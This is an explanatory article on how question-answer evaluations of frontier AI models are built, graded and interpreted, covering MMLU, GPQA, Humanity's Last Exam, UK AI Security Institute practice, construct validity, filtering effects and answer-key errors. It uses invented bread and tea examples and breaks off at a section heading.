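# Question-answer evaluations of frontier AI models: how they are built, checked and interpreted

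## What a question-answer evaluation is and what it is used for

A question-answer evaluation is a test that puts a fixed set of questions to an AI model and scores its answers. Evaluators use the score as evidence of what the model knows or can work out. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When many groups run the same test and compare their results, they usually call it a benchmark.

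Other kinds of tests include agent evaluations, in which the model uses tools over many steps to complete a task, and red-teaming, in which people try to get around a model's safeguards. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, leaves red-teaming out of its best-practice document on evaluations and warns that agent tests bring extra difficulties, such as designing the software around the model. A question-answer evaluation is simpler, and a single example can show all its parts.

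### From prompt to mark

Here is an invented question:

> Someone puts an open mug of hot tea on a kitchen scale. An hour later the scale reads 12 grams less. Where did the 12 grams go, and would the reading have dropped as much with a tight lid on the mug?

The answer key is the recorded correct answer. In this case, the answer is that 12 grams of water evaporated into the air, and that a tight lid would have kept the vapour in, so the reading would hardly have changed.

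People can phrase that in many ways, so the key needs grading guidance, which is a set of written criteria for marking an open answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. An answer to the tea question is correct if it names evaporation and says that the lidded mug would lose little or nothing, partly correct if it makes only one of those points, and incorrect if it makes neither. For example, an answer that says only that tea weighs less once it has cooled is incorrect.

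This guidance doesn't say how to grade an answer that gets both points right but then falsely adds that a gram or two of the loss came from cooling. One grader would mark it correct because it includes both required points, while another would mark it down for the false addition. Somebody has to notice the problem and rewrite the guidance before the test is used.

The prompt is the question plus anything else the evaluator gives the model, such as a word limit or a few solved examples that show the expected form. Suppose the model's response is "The water evaporated. A lid would make no difference, because the tea would cool anyway." The first sentence is right, but the second is wrong.

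A grader then marks the response. The grader can be a person, a simple program that compares strings of text, or an automated grader, which is a language model prompted to mark answers. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a prompt template for an automated grader. AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, published the paper on 23 September 2024. The template instructs the grader to reason step by step, use no information from outside the guidance, and finish with one of four grades: C for correct, P for partly correct, I for incorrect, or N for no answer. N covers both refusals on ethical grounds and admissions of ignorance. The tea response above gets a P.

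A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a score based on one response is unreliable. AISI typically collects five responses per question and averages the grades. If the five grades for the tea question are C, P, C, C and I, and a P is worth half a mark, the model scores 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. An evaluator who gives no credit for a P would score the same responses at 60%. The headline score is the average over all the questions, of which there may be hundreds.

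A multiple-choice version of the test is much simpler to score. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ended each prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer and checked it against the key, so nobody had to judge the wording of an answer. However, random guessing scores 25% on average.

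### Validity, contamination and saturation

Validity is how well the evidence supports what a score is taken to mean, so the same score can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. For example, a right answer about the tea is decent evidence that a model can explain evaporation, weak evidence that it understands thermodynamics, and almost no evidence that it could help run a laboratory.

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers before or during the test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a question posted online with its answer may end up in the training data. The model can then recall the answer without working it out.

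A test is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum score, that it no longer separates them. On a test of 200 questions, scores of 97% and 98% differ by two questions, and two wrong entries in the answer key could produce that gap.

### From MMLU to HLE

Researchers have often built new tests because models saturated the old ones. In 2018 researchers introduced GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and within a year the top models scored above the human level on it. Models passed the human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues thought these tests measured the wrong thing. Models had by then trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but hardly any test covered the specialised knowledge in them.

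Hendrycks and colleagues responded with the test known as MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using the results of strong human test-takers where available and educated guesses elsewhere. They expected MMLU to be an "enduring and informative goalpost".

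Anyone can look up answers from free online sources, and a model may have trained on them. Rein and colleagues addressed the first problem in 2023 with GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote for it. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with full web access. Experts in the field scored 65%. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time. Evaluators now mostly run GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

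"Google-proof" describes how hard it was to find an answer when the questions were new. That difficulty no longer protects the evaluation once the questions and their answer key circulate online.

By the time Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) appeared in 2025, the best models had passed 90% on MMLU. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium give this as the reason for building a harder test. HLE has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, while GPQA covers three sciences. Only 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest require a short exact answer, so guessing raises a score less than it does on MMLU or GPQA. The organisers also keep a private set of unpublished test questions to check whether models have become good at the public questions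 in particular.

The first scores on HLE were very low, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 2.7% and its o1 at 8.0%. GPT-5, which came out after the questions were public, scored 25.3%. The HLE consortium acknowledges that the first scores were low partly because the organisers had tried each question on several frontier models and rejected those that the models could answer. The consortium also expects HLE to saturate, and writes that even a high score alone would not show that a model can do research autonomously.

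All three tests avoid open-ended answers. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text was hard to grade, and the HLE organisers ban open-ended questions. This keeps grading cheap and consistent, but it leaves out explanations and advice, which are most of what people ask chatbots for.

### Who runs these tests

AI developers run question-answer evaluations to compare a new model with its predecessors and with rival models. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen cite the evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the developer Anthropic, as a typical case. Public benchmarks suit this purpose because everyone can run the same questions, but the developer still grades its own model.

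Independent evaluators exist partly for that reason. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) argues that outsiders can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest, including over which risks to test for. AISI does not think the science is good enough for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe. Some independent work is about the tests themselves. In AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the results of 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks to show how evaluators could state the uncertainty of a score more precisely.

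Governments also use question sets to screen models for dangerous knowledge, especially in chemistry and biology. Public benchmarks are little help with this. HLE, for example, excludes anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators cannot safely test whether a model would help someone cause large-scale harm by letting it try. Asking it about the underlying science is safer, but evaluators then have to show that its answers are good evidence of whether it would help.

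The British government's AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, listed "safety-relevant question sets" among its techniques in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* in February 2024. By May of that year, it was reporting its first results (AISI 2024). It scored whether answers were correct, and separately whether models complied with harmful requests and whether they completed tasks such as coding challenges. Its chemistry and biology questions cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. AISI later reported that in 2024 it had tested the first model to outscore biology PhD holders on the biology questions.

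In the United States, NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind data, which no model could have seen beforehand. The programme begins with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST has also drafted guidance for automated benchmarks and asked for comments, with a deadline of March 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

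### How the UK AI Security Institute does it

The account by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen is useful because it follows the whole job from first draft to human comparison, and because AISI mostly uses the open-ended questions that the public benchmarks avoid. They give two reasons for that choice. Open questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and they stop a model from reaching the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. The work has five steps:

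1. **Draft the questions.** A question should bear on a particular way in which AI could lead to harm, and it should sound like the person who would be asking in that situation. It should be clear about what it wants. It should also be new enough that a web search or a good memory will not answer it.
2. **Write the grading guidance.** The evaluators revise question and guidance together, usually over two or three rounds in which people or AI systems attempt the questions. Trouble in grading the attempts is a sign that the guidance needs work, as with the tea that lost "a gram or two" by cooling.
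3. **Elicit the model's best performance.** Elicitation means the prompts, tools and settings used to draw that performance out. The evaluators tune these on one part of the question set and measure the result on another part, which they have kept out of the tuning.
4. **Set up the automated grader.** Experts grade a sample of responses by hand, and the evaluators check that the grader agrees with them and does not favour answers from particular sources. For a new AI system the sample is typically 50 answers per question set.
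5. **Obtain human baselines.** People answer the same questions for comparison. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that humans can do, while novices in a hurry are closer to an average user working without the AI system.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call these evaluations the "broadest and most rapid tool" that AISI has. Responses are 100 to 400 words long and software does most of the grading, so a small team can test a new model on a wide range of questions. According to AISI's *Early lessons*, its lightest tier of testing, which is fully automated, takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The heaviest tier includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with AI help than with existing tools such as internet search. That tier can take several weeks,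 and red-teamers usually try each scenario only once.

For a full assessment, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would always combine question sets with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised controlled trials. AISI advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror the way people use a model, better elicitation might have raised the score, and graders make mistakes. A model can write a flawless paragraph on evaporation and still be poor help to a beginner whose distillation has gone wrong, because the beginner may not know what to ask or may leave out an important detail. AISI has shifted its own attention accordingly, and most of the testing work it describes on its blog in 2026 concerns agents, cyber attacks and red-teaming.

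Question sets are still run first because they take fewer resources than other tests. In AISI's scheme, a worrying or surprising result in the light tier triggers the heavier ones. The institute considers it an open question how well the lighter tests predict the results of the heavier ones, and it names false negatives as one way the prediction could fail. If a question set misses a dangerous capability, the heavier tests that might have found it may never be run.

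## Deciding what to measure and writing the questions

People building an evaluation have to start with the claim they want the score to support, because different claims need different questions. Suppose a company wants to say that its chatbot can help a beginner work out why a loaf of bread went wrong. A test of 200 facts about yeast would be quick to write and easy to grade, but a chatbot could get all 200 right and still be no use to someone with a flat loaf. The same questions would be fine if the company only wanted to say that the chatbot can answer a wide range of factual questions about yeast.

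### Claims and constructs

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework from researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech, separates claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is an outcome evaluators can observe, such as how many questions from last year's bar exam a model gets right. A construct is an abstract quality they can only infer, such as skill in legal reasoning. Claims about constructs are usually more interesting, and they need more support.

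Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence about the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and describes several kinds of evidence for it. A test has content validity if it covers every important part of the construct, so a bread test with thirty questions about yeast and none about ovens would have little. The test would have good ecological validity if its questions resembled the ones beginners ask, and good predictive validity if people baked better bread with advice from the higher-scoring models.

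Evaluators can also compare scores across tests. Scores on the bread test should rise and fall with scores on other tests of kitchen troubleshooting (convergent validity), and much less with scores on a spelling test (discriminant validity). If they track spelling scores just as closely, the bread test is probably measuring something general, such as how well a model follows instructions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 benchmarks.

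NIST published its draft AI 800-2 in January 2026 for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. The first of its three parts covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should write down what they intend to measure (the construct) and how they will use the results. They should then document what each candidate benchmark measures, and whether it measures the construct directly or is only a proxy. Benchmarks suit structured, checkable tasks that are stable over time better than tasks that are subjective, change over time or include human participants.

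NAAIMES guidance from July 2026 builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to state what their definition of the construct leaves out, to measure the construct's components separately and to read the questions where they can. If a benchmark is only related to the target, evaluators need use cases, threat models or expert judgement to connect the two. NAAIMES also warns that the decision to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. In the bread example, this can lead a company to test 200 facts about yeast.

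A proxy can also get worse with use. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Developers who work to raise a benchmark score may raise it without improving the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice could get from a model (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The best models were about 67% accurate, but accuracy does not measure uplift, which is a change in what a person can do. Showing uplift would also require evidence that novices could use the answers and could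 not easily have found them elsewhere.

In August 2026, NIST went further towards tailor-made tests with a second draft, AI 200-2, which was open for comment until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of relying on a standard test.

### How 445 papers handled it

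Bean and colleagues studied how well researchers do all this in practice. They searched 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, for keywords related to benchmarks and language models. This left 2,189 papers, which they cut to 522 by using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen the abstracts. Then 29 experts reviewed those by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each. They found at least one weakness in almost every paper.

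| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what it is measuring | 78.2% |
| The paper gives evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares its benchmark with others on similar subjects | 35.2% |
| The paper includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| At least some questions come from whatever data was easy to get | 27.0% |
| At least some questions are a random sample from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
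| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions counted in the first row to be contested, because researchers disagree about terms such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the papers therefore have a definition that is both written down and widely accepted.

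Questions taken from easily available data can bias a test in ways that are hard to see. AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them doesn't predict how it will do on the same mathematics with awkward numbers. Answer formats can also distort scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a fixed structure such as JSON, a way of laying out data for computers. A model that gives the right answer but misplaces a bracket may then score the same as one that gives a wrong answer.

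The percentages are rough. A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses tests that companies released without peer review, and its coverage ends before HLE.

Three of the eight recommendations apply before anyone runs a model. Researchers should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, and choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. The other five cover reusing old datasets, contamination, statistics, error analysis, and a written argument for the test's validity.

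Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. It does well on several points, since its creators wrote the problems from scratch, said what they were testing, and had people check the set before release. They also noted that the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension and partly from logical reasoning, but the score doesn't separate the two. A model can also reason correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather let every model answer with an expression, such as 17 × 24, and have the scoring program calculate the result. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and that people who read it as a test of logical reasoning need to explain the connection.

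### Four tests of a good question

At AISI, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen use four tests when they draft a question: relevance, perspective, clarity and originality. They want to avoid questions that are too easy for a right answer to support the claim being tested, and questions that are hard for reasons unrelated to that claim. Their questions concern dangerous capabilities, so the examples here are invented and use the earlier claim that a chatbot can help a beginner who has baked a bad loaf.

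Relevance depends on what a run of correct answers would show. "In which century did scientists establish that yeast is alive?" has a clear answer, the nineteenth, which has no bearing on anyone's loaf. A relevant question gives the model a loaf to diagnose:

> My bread rose nicely and the crust was brown, so I took it out. It's cold now and the middle is still gummy. What went wrong, and what should I do next time?

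The loaf was underbaked, and the beginner should bake the next one longer, covering it with foil if the crust gets too dark. A model that keeps getting questions like this right shows some of the claimed ability.

For AISI, relevance means relevance to a risk model, an account of who might cause harm with AI and how. The institute developed its risk models alongside the questions. It used early results to inform the risk models, then regrouped and extended the question sets in response to the more detailed risk models.

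The test of perspective is about who is asking. "How does osmotic stress affect fermentation by *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*?" might come from a microbiologist, but hardly from a beginner with a bag of flour. Beginners also get things wrong, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest building a likely misconception into the question:

> My dough hardly rose. Next time I'm going to mix the yeast with boiling water to wake it up. How long should I leave it after that?

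A useful answer would explain that boiling water kills yeast and suggest lukewarm water, rather than just give a number of minutes. The microbiologist's question can't be used to test whether a model notices this kind of mistake. For expert users, AISI suggests making questions difficult in the opposite way, such as by combining several fields of research.

Clarity is a matter of fit between the question and the grading guidance. Take "What affects how fast dough rises?", with guidance that requires at least two factors from a list of five. A model that gives an excellent explanation of temperature and stops there has answered the question and loses marks anyway. The repair is to ask for what the guidance requires:

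> My kitchen is cold and my dough rises slowly. Give me two things I could change to speed it up, apart from adding more yeast.

The opposite mistake is to put more into the guidance than the question asks for. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that if a question asks only for the name of the British prime minister, the guidance should not mention when that person took office. Otherwise, an automated grader may mark down an answer that gives only the name.

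A question fails on originality if a quick search or a good memory will answer it. "Why didn't my bread rise?" has been a standard question for as long as there have been baking websites, and a model can recite the usual list of causes. A new situation gives it something to work out:

> I split a batch of dough between two tins, left one by the warm oven and the other on a cold windowsill, and baked both after an hour. The first loaf is lovely and the second is a brick. Is my yeast dead?

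The yeast is alive, because the same yeast raised the first loaf. The second tin needed more time. A model that only recites the usual list of causes will probably get this wrong, because "dead yeast" is near the top of that list.

In AISI's experience, writers often make questions "exam-like" and lose sight of the real situation. An exam version of the last question might give the weight of the flour, the two temperatures and the rising time, and ask for the effect of temperature on the rate of fermentation. The writer has already picked out the facts that matter and named the principle, which a beginner would need help to do. Exam-like questions can therefore make a model look more useful to a novice than it is. They can also make it look less useful, if it loses marks over a technicality that would not matter in a kitchen.

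An exam-like question is fine when the claim is about academic knowledge. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) describes a small paired bone in the muscles of a hummingbird's tail and asks how many paired tendons it supports, with a number as the only permitted answer. This would be a strange question to ask a chatbot, but it suits HLE, which sets out to measure how well models answer closed academic questions.

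### GPQA: trying the questions on people

GPQA and HLE both needed questions that were hard in a relevant way, but their makers used different methods to get them. GPQA's makers tested questions on people. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, two experts in the field, each with a PhD or working towards one, independently answered every specialist-written question. Skilled people from outside the field tried the same questions with web access. A question entered the Diamond subset only if both experts answered it correctly and most of the outsiders did not.

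The experts' correct answers suggest that a question is clear and has a defensible answer, while the outsiders' failures suggest that answering it takes more than general intelligence and a search engine. Requiring both removed more than half of the set, leaving 198 of the original 448 questions (44%) in Diamond.

The outsiders' failures are evidence that a question is hard only if they tried to answer it. AISI found that when a question looked too hard, some of the people it paid to answer entered a short wrong answer and moved on. If the GPQA outsiders had done that, easy questions would have passed as hard ones. They spent more than half an hour per question on average, which is the best evidence that they took the work seriously.

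Some bad questions also pass the expert condition, because experts can guess the recorded answer from the four options. If 100 questions were so badly worded that experts could only guess, each expert would have a one-in-four chance of picking the recorded answer. Both would pick it about one time in sixteen, so around six of the 100 questions would pass. Questions entered the Diamond subset only if the experts who checked them got them right, so a human baseline for the subset has to come from other experts.

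### HLE: trying the questions on models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a much bigger operation, in which nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. To attract them, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors had to supply an answer and a detailed solution with each question.

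Before a contributor could submit a question, four frontier models of the time tried to answer it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Two more versions of o1 also tried questions without images. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. The rule for multiple choice was looser because models can guess, and Phan and colleagues give two versions of it. According to the main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, but according to the appendix, one model could get the question right.

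The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. The 70,000 probably includes many repeat attempts at the same question, because the organisers encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding more options, if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields gave each of the 13,000 questions one to three reviews, mainly to help contributors who knew their subject but had never written for an AI test. In the second round, organisers and trained expert reviewers approved the final questions, including the 2,500 in the public set, from those that had done well in the first, though some errors remained.

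After releasing the questions, HLE's organisers ran models with and without search tools and flagged every question that a model answered correctly only with search. People then checked the flagged questions and removed those that were easy to find online. Frontier models scored about the same before and after the removals. GPQA's makers had people search the web during construction, whereas HLE's did most of this work after release and used models to search.

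### Hard for outsiders or hard for models

Testing questions on people is slow. At half an hour each, one outsider would need 224 hours to answer GPQA's 448 questions. At that rate, HLE's 70,000 attempts would have taken one person 35,000 hours, or nearly twenty years of full-time work. A model answers in minutes at most, so HLE's organisers could check questions in over a hundred subjects while the contributors were still writing them.

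The two methods also produce different kinds of difficulty. A GPQA question separates people with training in a field from people without it, and will still do so in ten years. It supports a claim about expertise fairly directly. But questions that are hard for people may be easy for a model that has read most of the scientific literature, so GPQA's method does not guarantee a test that is hard for models.

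Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) filters out questions that current models answer correctly, which guarantees that the remaining questions are difficult for models, at least for a while. It is less clear why they are difficult. A model may fail a question because it lacks expert knowledge, misreads a diagram, or gives a correct answer that the answer key has wrong. The HLE rules allow trivia and questions about local customs as well as graduate-level problems, provided that the answer is specific and experts accept it. The same models can therefore fail two questions when only one requires academic expertise. Human reviewers have to spot the difference, because the filter only checks whether models fail.

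### Why scores near zero are hard to read

Filtering out the questions that models can answer also removes most of the information about what they can do. In an invented example, experts write 1,000 questions, and the organisers try each one once on model A and keep those it gets wrong. Model A always answers 500 of the 1,000 correctly, answers another 300 correctly one time in five, and always gets the remaining 200 wrong.

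| Type of question | Written | Left after the filter | Correct on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A is always right | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A is right one time in five | 300 | 240 | 48 |
| Model A is never right | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 | 48 |

Model A scores 56% on the questions as the experts wrote them. The organisers kept 440 questions, all of which the model had missed, so its initial score on that set was zero. When they run the same model on the 440 again, it scores 11%. This increase doesn't show that the model improved, because it comes from questions the model happened to miss the first time.

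Similarly, models scored above zero on the finished HLE because, as Phan and colleagues explain, their answers vary from run to run. The organisers left in questions that models sometimes answer correctly instead of filtering harder. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress, and that the true minimum of what models can do on the test remains unknown.

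Guessing makes the lowest scores even harder to interpret. About 600 of HLE's 2,500 questions are multiple-choice. If each had five options, a program that picked letters at random and left everything else blank would get about 120 right, or 4.8% overall. With ten options each, it would get 2.4%. In the first published results, from early 2025, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored between 2.7% and 4.6%. Accuracy alone could not distinguish these models from the random program, though all four could answer a wide range of science questions.

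The filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose model B would also score 56% on the original 1,000 questions, but which questions it gets right is unrelated to which ones model A gets right. Model B would then get about 56% of the surviving 440 right, against 11% for model A, although the two are equally good. Real models have much more in common, so the distortion should be far smaller. It could still matter when comparing models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. On HLE's text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and the newer o3-mini scored 13.4%. The organisers had used o1 but not o3-mini to reject questions, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gap is due to that. Being left out of the filter did not guarantee a high score, since Grok 2 was also left out and scored only 3.0% on the full test.

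Higher scores are easier to interpret, because neither guessing nor a few lucky runs can account for them. But even a score of 25% on HLE does not mean that a model can answer a quarter of the questions experts would ask, since the organisers had already removed those that were easy for earlier models. Evaluators who filter against models could avoid much of this problem by keeping a random sample of the rejected questions and testing models on those too. In the invented example, model A would get about 512 of the 560 rejected questions right on a second run. Adding its 48 correct answers on the questions that were kept brings its score back to 560 out of 1,000.

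## Checking that the answer key is right

Errors in the answer key cause correct answers to be marked wrong and give credit to models that repeat the question writer's mistake. This problem is worst on hard tests, because few people can check the answers. HLE's organisers also chose questions because models disagreed with the key, which can happen when either the model or the key is wrong.

### What can be wrong with a question

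The simplest fault is a wrong key. In speculative decoding, a draft model speeds up a language model by proposing the next words, which the main model accepts or rejects. One HLE question asks for the expected share of proposals accepted when the same model plays both parts. The key was "less than 1", on the grounds that the hardware arithmetic differs slightly between the two runs. But the acceptance rule compares the probabilities the two models give to a word, and identical models give identical probabilities, so in theory the answer is exactly 1. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the key to 1 in *HLE-Verified*, their audit of all 2,500 public questions.

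Other questions are ambiguous. "How long does bread dough need?" could be about rising or baking, and a model gets no credit if it picks the reading the author didn't intend.

Some questions are clear enough but have several defensible answers. One HLE question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the answer in the key was oganesson. But laboratories have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, chemists predict that it would be a solid, and published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A chemist could reasonably exclude it too and give a different answer.

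Finally, a question may be unanswerable because it leaves out necessary information or gives wrong information. Nobody can say how many minutes a dough will take to double, for example, without knowing how warm the kitchen is. One HLE chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, so its numbers could not add up until the auditors corrected the masses.

It isn't always clear which of these faults a question has. An engineer who has seen the acceptance rate come out slightly below 1 on real hardware might say that the speculative decoding question had two defensible answers, not a wrong key. The classification still matters because each fault needs a different repair. A wrong key needs a new answer, an ambiguous question needs new wording, and a question with two good answers needs a key that accepts both.

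Zhai and colleagues sort faults into 19 types: five in the question, four in the answer and ten in the question writer's worked solution. Faults in the solution don't affect scores, because graders only use the question and the answer, but they are a reason to check the answer more closely. In the five subjects they broke down, most faulty answers were incorrect, from roughly 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The rest were vague, incomplete or badly formatted.

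### How many HLE answers are wrong?

In their 2025 paper *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues presented MMLU-Redux, a re-checked set of MMLU questions. Zhai and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that errors in a large benchmark can affect how models rank.

HLE's answer key may be no more reliable than MMLU's, even though specialists wrote HLE's questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, found some of the official answers puzzling when it tested its agent on HLE's chemistry and biology questions. It then used the agent and independent experts to audit all 321 text-only questions in those subjects. In July 2025 it reported in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points), or about 93 questions, and supported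 about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

The HLE team replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Before releasing the test, the team had recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organisers, authors and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The team used the results to identify types of question that often contained errors, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar ones. It then audited a fresh sample of 200 and estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

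After FutureHouse's audit, the team ran another review, this time of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found about 18% disagreement. If it had counted every question to which even one expert objected, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The team argues that one objection is not enough, because in several cases a reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was right.

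An invented example shows how much the counting rule can matter. Of 100 questions, 15 are faulty. Three reviewers read every question. Each notices a fault 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound question 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule for flagging a question | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 14.9 | 12.1 | 27% |
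| At least two reviewers object | 13.4 | 0.6 | 14% |

The same reviewers, checking the same questions, can produce a rate of 27% or 14% depending on how their judgments are combined. The majority rule gives a much better estimate in this example, but only because the reviewers are equally good. If only one of the three knows the relevant subfield, the other two may outvote that reviewer and be wrong. An audit should therefore report its rule and the number of reviewers along with its rate.

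The HLE team also makes two weaker points in its defence. First, it says some answers come from the question authors' hands-on research, so a literature search won't confirm them. That may be true, but then nobody else can easily check the key either. Second, it says some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that proved the answer.

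A question about what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating illustrates the second point. The answer key gives nectar. Most of the other options are species from New Zealand, which has no snakeflies, so a careful reader can reach nectar by elimination. FutureHouse looked for a record of a snakefly eating nectar and couldn't find one. HLE's own rules required more than an answer that can be deduced from the options. The answer had to be specific, unambiguous and accepted by experts in the field.

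Even by the HLE team's own count, experts disagreed with the answer key on nearly one in five biology, chemistry and health questions. With so many answers in dispute, no one can interpret a difference of two or three points between models on these questions.

### How filtering against models collects bad keys

Ríos traces the errors to the way HLE's organisers selected questions, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 5% have wrong keys. Current models solve 80% of the sound questions and never give the wrong answer listed in a faulty key. The organisers reject every question on which a model's answer matches the key. This leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

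| Type of question | Submitted | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 950 | 760 | 190 |
| Wrong key | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 240 |

Questions with wrong keys were 5% of the submissions but are 21% of the finished test (50 out of 240), because the filter removed four-fifths of the questions with correct keys and none of those with wrong ones.

The effect gets stronger as models improve. If models solved half of the sound questions, 475 of them would remain and 9.5% of the test would be faulty. If they solved 95%, only about 48 would remain, and more than half of the test questions would have a wrong key. A method that was tolerable with 2024 models could therefore produce a very bad test with 2026 models, even if the question writers were just as careful.

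Human review after the filter can bring the share of wrong keys back down, but it has to be accurate. To return to 5% in the example, reviewers would have to find 40 of the 50 wrong keys without discarding any sound questions. HLE's reviewers mostly checked whether questions followed the guidelines, and they did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later offered rewards to people who reported errors.

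Two experts checked each GPQA Diamond question, a safeguard that HLE lacked. However, a question was included only if most of the outsiders who tried it got it wrong, and outsiders will miss nearly every question whose answer key is wrong. Like HLE's filter, this condition raises the share of questions with wrong keys, so GPQA Diamond relied on its experts to catch them.

### Repairing HLE

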